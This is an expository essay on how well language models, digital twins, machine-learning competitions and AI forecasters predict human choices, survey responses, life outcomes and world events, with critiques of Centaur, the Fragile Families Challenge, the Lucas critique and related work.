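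Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. The average loss per response was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for established cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task. A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. But it had an advantage, because it could adapt to each person by reading her earlier choices, while each cognitive model used the same parameters for everybody.

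Three further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. These are the average losses:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing repeatedly among three sources of reward instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive model for two sources of reward did only slightly better with three than random guessing, which gives a loss of 1.10 for three options. The change was smaller for Centaur, since Psych-101 includes similar tasks with more than three options. On logical reasoning, which was new to it, Centaur typically gave a person's answer a probability of only 19%, compared with Llama's 15%.

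In all these tests, Centaur predicted each choice from the person's real earlier choices. In a few tasks, Binz and colleagues also had it make choices based on its own earlier ones, so errors could have compounded. In a task with two sources of reward, it earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar option to a similar degree.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of a person's choices. They found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text described no task, but did worse in other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

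The final version of the Centaur paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports that Centaur scored well above the estimated noise ceiling in two experiments. This was possible because the estimate did not account for any information that one choice gives about the next. When Centaur predicted each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models, at about half of the ceiling.

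Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They made three versions:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the keys that the person had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever came before or after.

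Centaur's predictions became worse in every version, so it makes some use of the missing text. But it still predicted people better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks when it had no instructions or was told to output J, and in two of the four when it had only the keys.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. The order to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the text after it still showed a real person pressing other keys. Anyone trying to predict her choices would soon have noticed that she was not following the order. Also, when the instructions were removed, the text still included the points that each choice earned, which reveal much of the task.

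The version with only the keys is more informative, because it suggests that people's choices follow patterns over time, such as repeating or alternating, which the cognitive models miss. These patterns are real human behaviour, like the oil analysts' habit of repeating their last forecast, but a model can use them to predict well without having learned how people respond to the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that one has to examine the training data carefully before interpreting such scores.

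The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues criticise Centaur more broadly in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They object that it has not been severely tested on the effects that matter to psychological theory. They also say that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady (2025) reports two of the critics' examples, in which Centaur recalled far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times.

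Binz and colleagues had tested reaction times differently, using the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions, because people usually take longer to respond when they are less certain what to do. A statistical model based on this uncertainty accounted for 58% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 38% for the cognitive models. Centaur's probabilities therefore contain information about how long people take to respond, even though its written answers about reaction times are absurd.

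Before these criticisms appeared, Binz defended the model in The New York Times (2025) with the example of a game in which people predict another player's moves. People do this well when the other player is human and badly when an artificial strategy generates the moves. Centaur showed the same difference, predicting human players with 64% accuracy and artificial ones with 35%. This is good evidence that it had learned something specific to people, but that could be patterns in the order of their choices.

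Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that behaved just like a person might explain nothing, since a good fit does not show how people decide. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes the same point about language models in general.

A good predictor can still help people find an explanation. In one experiment from Psych-101, participants chose between two products after seeing how four experts of differing reliability had rated them. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model, which fitted the choices better than three older theories but much worse than Centaur did. They then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people had sometimes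 sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A model that averaged the two rules fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and it is easy to understand.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experimenters often want to predict only an average effect, such as how much a message changes opinion and in which direction, rather than each person's choice. For the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as such people would in each condition, and used the difference in its answers between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 effects measured in the experiments.

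The version published in 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Its predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies not published or posted before its training data ended, so its accuracy did not come simply from memorised results. In a second archive, with 606 effects from 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but similar to those for pooled expert forecasts.

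GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, which a high correlation can hide. More complicated results are harder to predict. In a study described in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

### Why general models exaggerate effects

Researchers often express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, which is

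d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation within the groups.

Suppose that people rate a policy 4.0 out of 7 on average, or 4.3 after reading an argument for it, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect size d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is then 0.2. If a language model gets both averages right but its simulated people have a standard deviation of only 0.3, d comes out as 1.0. This is five times the true value, and the error comes entirely from simulated people varying too little.

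The averages can be wrong for a similar reason. If an argument raises support for the policy from 45% to 55%, and a model always gives the most common answer, the simulated support jumps from 0% to 100%.

Ye and colleagues think that training a language model to be a helpful assistant concentrates its probability on the most common response, because the training rewards answers that most raters like. To counteract this in Chiron, they needed examples of how widely people's answers vary. Published experiments often give only averages and standard deviations, so the researchers constructed artificial participants whose answers matched those figures for 63 studies. They trained Chiron on the same question many times with different answers, so it could lower its loss only by distributing its probability the way people's answers are distributed.

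Ye and colleagues then tested Chiron on 15 other studies. Its average error in d was 0.224, against 1.254 to 3.895 for three leading general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In one study, all three gave the same answer for every simulated participant in some conditions. The smaller model from which Chiron was made had an error of 0.798 before they trained it. This is weak evidence that more training as an assistant makes a model worse at this task, because the smaller model and the three leading ones differ in many other ways.

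The general models did much better on the direction of effects. They and Chiron's starting model correctly predicted the direction of 33 to 35 of the 42 effects, and Chiron correctly predicted 38. Guessing at random would get half of them right, but guessing that every hypothesis was correct would probably do much better, because so many published experiments confirm what their authors expected.

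Chiron is no better overall than the other models at predicting which results will be statistically significant. Out of 53 tests, it correctly predicted 20 significant results and 14 null ones, 34 in total. The other models correctly predicted 29 to 31 significant results but only two to five null ones, because they predicted an effect in nearly every test. Each therefore got between 31 and 36 right. Chiron would be more useful to someone who wants to avoid running experiments that will produce null results.

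The same concentration of answers distorts simulated opinion polls. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report from the Pew Research Center, finds that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. A model can understate differences within groups while overstating differences between them. For example, if 60% of one party and 40% of another support a policy, a model that gives every member their party's most common answer removes all disagreement within each party and widens the gap between the parties from 20 points to 100.

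### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that is given information about one real person and has to answer as that person would. The best-known study of digital twins used transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. It reported an accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. This figure is a normalised score, calculated by dividing the twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a twin that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%.

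In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They also describe a second study, in which researchers built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins had a raw accuracy of 72% and a normalised accuracy of 88%, but neither figure shows how well a model would have done without any information about the person.

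Peng and colleagues made that comparison by inviting people from the second study to take part in 19 new studies and asking each person's twin the same questions. The new studies covered 164 outcomes, ranging from views on hiring by algorithm to willingness to share misinformation. Accuracy was measured as 1 minus the average distance between the person's and the twin's answers, as a share of the scale's range. For example, if the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

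| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No language model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly above the 0.734 reached by a model given no information about the person, and random answers reach 0.629. Adding hundreds of the person's answers to demographic facts did not significantly improve accuracy.

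They did improve the correlation. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins given only their background might both answer 3, while twins given more information might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is off by one point in both cases, but the second pair is in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, because it means the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question.

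The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but it compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by giving the popular answer to each question. If nearly everyone approves of kindness and disapproves of theft, any twin that gives those answers will match nearly anyone's pattern of answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap with newer models. Correlations across questions were medium to large, while correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and, in about half of the tasks, no higher than expected by chance.

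Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people:

- They were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer to those of a model that knew only demographic facts than to those of the real people.
- They represented some groups better than others, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics.
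- They leaned towards certain opinions, such as trust in other people and acceptance of technology.
- They were too rational and knew too much.

To predict people's mistakes, a language model has to avoid relying on the facts it has learned. Zhang and Ma give examples of models failing to do this. In a classic experiment on anchoring, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which influences their guesses. One model gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. When asked about a vaccine that carries a risk of its own, around 45% of people typically refuse it, while five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Depending on the model, twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 known biases.

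These failures do not seem to come from one badly chosen model. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and no version had a correlation above 0.232. On the similar task of predicting the rest of a person's record from part of it, Chiron was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for the three leading general models. Ye and colleagues do not report how often people would repeat their own answers, so it is unclear how much better a model could do.

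A language model can also have a low average error while completely failing to tell people apart. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. Two smaller models had an even lower error, 0.47, without being given any posts.

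Random draws are an easy standard to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error about 29% smaller than drawing at random from the same curve. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the group, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The group's median score was 4.25, so a model that rated everyone as fairly open would have looked accurate on average. Di Cursi and colleagues tested old models, and newer ones may infer more from the posts, but anyone testing those could also make the mistake of comparing them with random draws.

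### How much data a language model replaces

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure what a language model's knowledge is worth by asking how much data it could replace. If e_N is the expected error of an ordinary learning algorithm trained on N people, and e_LLM is the language model's error, the equivalent sample size is

N* = the smallest N for which e_N ≤ e_LLM.

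This measure resembles the equivalent number of observations in the CPC18 competition, which used the average behaviour of n people in the same problem as the comparison. The comparison here is with an algorithm that can learn how the outcome depends on age, education, occupation and other facts.

The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of people from a large American household survey and asked it to predict four things about each person. The 2021 data came out in October 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended. The last column gives lower limits at 95% confidence, one for each of two learning algorithms.

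| What GPT-4 predicted | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone owns or rents a home | 24% wrong | 590 and 676 people |
| Whether someone drinks | 40% wrong | 41 and 59 people |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | 17 and 20 people |
| Whether someone smokes | 23% wrong | 1 person |

GPT-4 was about equally accurate on smoking and home ownership, but its predictions were as useful as hundreds of observations for home ownership and possibly of no use for smoking. This can happen when one answer is much more common than the other. If 13% of people smoke, someone who asks one person and predicts that everybody will give the same answer will be wrong about 23% of the time on average (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). GPT-4's error on smoking was no lower than that. The figures would probably be different for current models, but this comparison would still help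 distinguish a model that knows about people from one that was tested on a question most people answer the same way.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A model that predicts new people well may still do worse on new kinds of questions. Chiron was right 52.2% of the time in the domains it was trained on and 39.1% of the time in four other domains. Some of that drop came from the new questions being harder, since the general models did worse on them too. But Chiron's lead over the best general model shrank from 9.7 percentage points to 2.1, so most of what it gained from training did not carry over to the new domains.

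Published experiments can be a misleading test of how well a model handles new tasks. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new one. The twins had probably learned the classic result from the literature. GPT-4's success with unpublished survey experiments shows that models can do more than recall results, although those experiments may still resemble earlier ones.

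Language models are best at predicting the direction of a simple effect, which is also the least demanding target because it requires only the sign of a difference between two averages. Their predictions of group averages are good enough for a rough first look. Peng and colleagues' twins missed these averages by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which the researchers compare to the error from surveying about ten people. That may be adequate for trying out a questionnaire, but not for replacing a poll of a thousand people. Predictions of how one person differs from similar people are still weak, and anyone who needs them for a new kind of question will have to collect answers from real people.

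## Why life courses and world events are harder to predict than responses

A model can use January's news to predict what an oil analyst will say that month. Predicting what she will earn in six years is harder because she will make thousands of decisions before then, many of them in response to things that have not happened yet, such as a merger, an illness or a job offer from a friend. A forecast of her life has to cover those events as well as her responses to them.

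Errors also add up over time. If a predictor is right 90% of the time at each of ten successive steps in people's lives, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole path right with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That share would rise to 90% if the errors all fell on the same people, and fall to zero if everyone had exactly one.

A wrong step need not spoil the final outcome, because different paths can lead to the same place. Much depends on whether the effects of a surprise fade or grow. Suppose an unpredictable shock hits a family's income every year, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and a share a of any earlier deviation carries over into the next year. After six years, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

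- $11,500 if a is 0.5, so that half of each deviation disappears every year
- $24,500 if a is 1, so that the effects of each shock last
- $101,000 if a is 1.5, so that each deviation grows by half every year.

The yearly shocks are the same size in all three cases. When deviations fade, a forecast for six years ahead is almost as good as one for next year.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues held a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to see how well anyone could predict children's lives. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), it used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The 160 teams received thousands of facts about each family, covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half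 of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the teenager's school grades, the teenager's perseverance, material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken job training.

The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 0 for a forecast no better than guessing the training families' average and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing that average. A regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

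A model with a low R² can still have a high rate of correct guesses. Only 6% of the training families had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, so someone who always predicted "no eviction" would be right about 94% of the time without knowing anything about a family. It was hard to predict which families would face eviction.

Six outcomes cover only a small part of a life. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The complex procedure beat a regression on one variable by a median of only 0.01. The researchers did not test the newest methods,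 and they used only half of the families so that they could save the other half for a final check.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. Most of these change slowly, so an earlier value predicts a later one well. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine matched the best of the thousands of models. Outcomes about parents had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers. Cantrell and colleagues also found that scales, which combine several answers, were more predictable than other outcomes, probably because some of the noise cancels out.

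Responses are not always easier to predict than life outcomes. Digital twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical survey question, less than the best entries achieved for school grades. Weighted sums of cues account for about 64% of the variation in people's judgements, but the researchers were mostly predicting how one judge's answers varied from case to case, and they knew the facts of each case. Differences between people are hard to predict, whether in their answers today or in their grades six years from now.

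### Where the errors come from

According to *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), the poor results could mean that sociologists understand children's lives less well than they thought, that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or that a few thousand families are too few for machine learning.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families to look for causes that were not in the data. According to the 2023 preprint, they conducted 114 interviews with 73 people. They used the Challenge's results to help choose the families, so that they could study both teenagers whose grades were far from the best algorithm's predictions and teenagers whose grades were close to them.

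They divide prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error comes from information the data do not capture. Some of what mattered to the families happened after the child was nine, so no earlier survey could have recorded it. Other things had already happened, but the survey had not asked about them or had measured them crudely. Learning error arises because an algorithm with limited data does not find the best possible rule. It is hard to avoid because lives combine so many facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million possible combinations, so most will not occur even once among 4,200 families.

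Interviews are good at finding possible causes but cannot show how much each one contributes. People who know how things turned out may also tell a neater story than anyone could have told beforehand. Lundberg and colleagues make a strong case that important facts were missing from the data, but they could not test whether a much larger sample would have helped.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

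*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The competition used two datasets, a survey of 1,382 people and government registers covering the whole population in that age range, about six million people.

The competition used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts one. The best model using the registers scored 0.59, and the best using the survey scored 0.76. The register model found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have one did. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to get. After the researchers corrected for this, the survey model still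 scored 0.63, though the margin of error was wide enough to include the register model's score. When both models made predictions for the same people, the survey model had the smaller error.

Unlike the register, the survey asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model that used only their answers scored 0.64, compared with 0.25 for one that used age, education, partnership and a few similar facts. A stated intention is a response, and it sums up much of what a person knows about their own life. Adding more records did not make up for the lack of this information in the register, where the model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training examples.

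People's intentions do not fully determine whether they have a child. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions were the only systematic influences, and conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were partly random. A model given the systematic influences scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for people like those in the survey, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. Chance in reproduction therefore accounts for between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. The rest could come from missing facts, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance, such as the end of a relationship.

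One entry in the Dutch competition was an adapted version of life2vec, a network that treats the events of a life like the words of a text. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec using Danish registers, which record events such as heart attacks, pay rises and moves. The original model scored 0.41 at predicting early death, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to *ASCENDgpt* (2025). In the competition, the adapted version scored 0.57, as did a language model trained on life histories written out in words. Both scored slightly below the winner, an ensemble of decision trees. The five leading register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, so another method might not find them either.

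How accurately anyone can predict a death depends on how far ahead they look and what they know about the person. life2vec used detailed records and predicted only a few years ahead. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* predicted people's age at death from basic social and demographic facts, and its best model had an R² of 0.013. Most of that model's predictions lay between 76 and 82, so they barely distinguished people who died young from those who died old.

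Richer information sometimes improves predictions a great deal. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. An essay shows directly how well a child writes, and this ability tends to last and affects later schooling. The result may not hold for children in today's schools.

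### The same songs in eight different worlds

Many outcomes depend on people who respond to one another. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied this in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

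Each world had roughly the same mixture of tastes and started with no downloads, but the worlds ended up with different hits. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th out of 48 songs in the group without download counts, first in one world and 40th in another. Popularity was more unequal in these worlds than in the group without download counts, and the inequality was greater when the website listed the songs in order of downloads. Still, the best songs, as judged by the group without download counts, rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well.

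An even simpler case shows that knowing exactly how people respond may not be enough to predict the outcome. Suppose two songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. We can model these listeners perfectly because we know the rule and it never changes. But the first song's eventual share is equally likely to be any value between 0% and 100%, because the first few choices are nearly random and later listeners reinforce them.

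The same process becomes predictable once it is under way. If the first song has 70% of the downloads after 100 listeners, its final share will typically be within about five percentage points of 70%. A forecaster can therefore do well by waiting, without understanding the listeners any better. People's own tastes limit the influence of earlier downloads, and Music Lab's visitors could hear a song before deciding whether to download it.

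### Why phone users seem 93% predictable

A person's location at a given hour can be much easier to predict than how their life will turn out. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Song, Qu and colleagues analysed three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users, which showed the nearest tower whenever they used their phones. They estimated that the best possible algorithm could predict a typical user's location in the next hour about 93% of the time.

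They did not build an algorithm that achieved this. They estimated the entropy of each person's next location, given where she had been before. For a typical user it was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between fewer than two equally likely places. They then used an inequality from information theory to find the highest accuracy Π that is consistent with an entropy of S bits and N possible locations:

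S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

With 64 locations and Π at 0.93, the right-hand side is 0.78 bits, close to the measured 0.8. A simple rule that predicted each user's most common location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. The 93% limit applies only to predictions from past locations, so someone who could also read the user's calendar might exceed it. It is also an estimate, because many hours had no phone record and the researchers had to allow for the gaps.

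The figure is high partly because people stay in the same place for hours. If a woman moves four times a day and spends the other 20 hours where she was an hour before, a rule that always predicts her last location is right 83% of the time but misses every move. A coarse map can also count her office and a café as the same location because they are near the same phone tower. Even if each hourly prediction had a 93% chance of being right and errors were independent, the chance of predicting a whole day correctly would be about 18%.

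*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar illusion in forecasts of scientific careers. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. It can never fall, so past values predict future ones well, even if the model has no information about what the scientist will discover.

### AI forecasters and human experts

World events combine all of these difficulties, but many questions about them are easier than they sound. A forecaster asked whether a government will fall this month can usually rely on most governments surviving most months. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, an EconoTimes report (2026), describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically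 biased in some highly consequential areas. Matching the rate is easier than knowing what will happen, since someone who gave every family in the Challenge a 6% chance of eviction would match the rate without distinguishing any family from another.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the usual kinds of short-term question. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an average squared error of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. These scores are equivalent to always giving what actually happened a probability of about 72% and 68%, respectively. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported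 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and teams of AI systems answer the same new questions. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), compared with about 20 a year earlier. Four of the ten still beat every individual AI system. The table shows the results by kind of question.

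| Test | Kind of question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Values in regular data series, such as share prices | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| ForecastBench | Events on prediction platforms | One named AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median in July 2026 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 63 yes-or-no questions | People ahead by 2.51 points |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 9 multiple-choice questions | People ahead by 5.02 points |
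| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 21 numerical questions | AI ahead by 3.47 points |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | All kinds | People ahead by 0.26 points |

The differences between kinds of question on Metaculus are based on too few questions to mean much. ForecastBench has more questions, but its superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and not in teams. This objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

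An AI system can also forecast events well by copying people. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found no clear evidence that any of 527 entries, including the superforecasters' median, beat the market price. The price combines many people's opinions, so a system that repeats it is predicting their judgement and relying on their understanding of the event.

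Other systems do their own research. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that an AI forecaster from Preseen, a company he works with, read election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another about the Pope's travels. Much of short-term forecasting is finding out what has already happened, which AI can do far faster than people.

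Evidence about longer horizons is much scarcer. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons from a week to ten years, but most of those that have resolved so far had short horizons. The spring questions on Metaculus all resolved within about five months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as an open question whether accuracy on short, well-defined questions carries over to distant and vaguer ones. An oil forecaster may predict next week's price well, because it will probably be near today's, and still have little idea whether a strait will close next year.

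Questions about what would follow if something else happened are also harder. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that researchers still expect them to trail the best superforecasters. Such forecasts are difficult to check because history happens only once, whereas the Music Lab researchers could compare eight versions of it. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and replay it many times.

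Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one within months. Alexander reports that the errors have gone in the same direction every year, which is stronger evidence of a pattern than a single miss.

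## Whether human regularity depends on a stable environment

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress year after year may be assuming an old rate of progress after the rate has increased. A model of a person could go wrong in a similar way. It learns from what the person did in particular surroundings, and the record may not show how much of the regularity came from the person and how much from the surroundings. For example, an analyst who has forecast oil at about $62 a barrel for years may have a fixed view of what it is worth, or she may be following a price that has hardly moved. These two rules give different forecasts only when the price jumps, so the model's user could not have told from its earlier scores that it had learned the wrong one.

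Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, borrows the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's view that machine learning requires a pattern the machine can find and a context that stays similar enough for the pattern to recur. Fagan argues that people keep breaking the second condition by innovating. In Fagan's example, if the Go champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. Fagan adds that truly spontaneous actions have no input from which a machine could compute them. If so, such actions can't be predicted with certainty, but a model of a person only has to get the probabilities right, and it can learn those if they stay the same.

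### Simon's ant

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant climbs a steep little dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path looks complicated enough to be mistaken for an expert skier's track. But the ant has only a general sense of where home is, and deals with obstacles as it reaches them. Simon concludes that the path's complexity comes from the surface of the beach. He thinks a machine the size of the ant might behave much like it by following a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round whatever it cannot climb.

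Simon then proposes that people are also quite simple, and that their behaviour looks complicated mostly because their environment is. He limits the discussion to thinking, and counts what a person remembers as part of the environment.

If he is right, a model's success depends on which rule it has learned. A model that had learned to go round obstacles would work on another beach. One that had learned to turn left after thirty centimetres might predict the ant perfectly on the old beach, because there is a pebble at that spot, but it would fail as soon as someone moved the pebble. A few trips across other beaches would show which rule was right, whereas both rules would fit even a thousand trips along the same route.

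Treating memory as environment makes people simpler but the environment harder to record. Write m for what a person remembers and believes. Then

P(y | s) = Σ P(y | s, m) P(m | s),

where the sum runs over everything she might remember. On Simon's view, the first factor on the right is fairly simple and steady. But most records contain the situation s and the response y without m. When people learn something new, P(m | s) changes, and so does P(y | s). The modeller then finds people responding differently to the same situation, which is concept shift. With m in the record, the same change would be covariate shift.

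### A spending rule that fails when taxes change

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas discussed the statistical models that economists fitted to past data and used to compare possible government policies. He accepted that these models forecast the near future well. But he argued that their simulations of new policies could give no useful information about the real consequences, because people who understood a new policy would change the habits that the models had measured.

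One of his examples is household spending. Suppose that people spend a share k of their permanent income, which is the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the income they expect. Their actual income varies, partly for lasting reasons and partly for passing ones, and they cannot tell the two apart. Their best estimate of future income is then a weighted average of present and past income, in which each year counts λ times as much as the year after it. An economist who studied these people would find the rule

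spending = k(1 − β) y_t + kβ(1 − λ) Σ λ^j y_(t−j).

Here y_t is this year's income, j is the number of years before this one, starting at 0, and β, a little below 1, is the value people put on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now.

This example puts invented numbers into Lucas's algebra. Let k be 0.9, β be 0.95 and λ be 0.6, and suppose the government announces a tax cut of $1,000 a year. If people know the cut is permanent, their permanent income rises by $1,000 and they spend $900 more from the first year. If they know it will last only one year, their permanent income rises by $50 and they spend $45 more. The fitted rule makes the same prediction for the first year in both cases, because it uses only income, which rises by the same amount.

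| Tax cut of $1,000 | Extra spending predicted by the fitted rule | Extra spending by people who understand the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $387 | $900 |
| For one year only | $387 | $45 |

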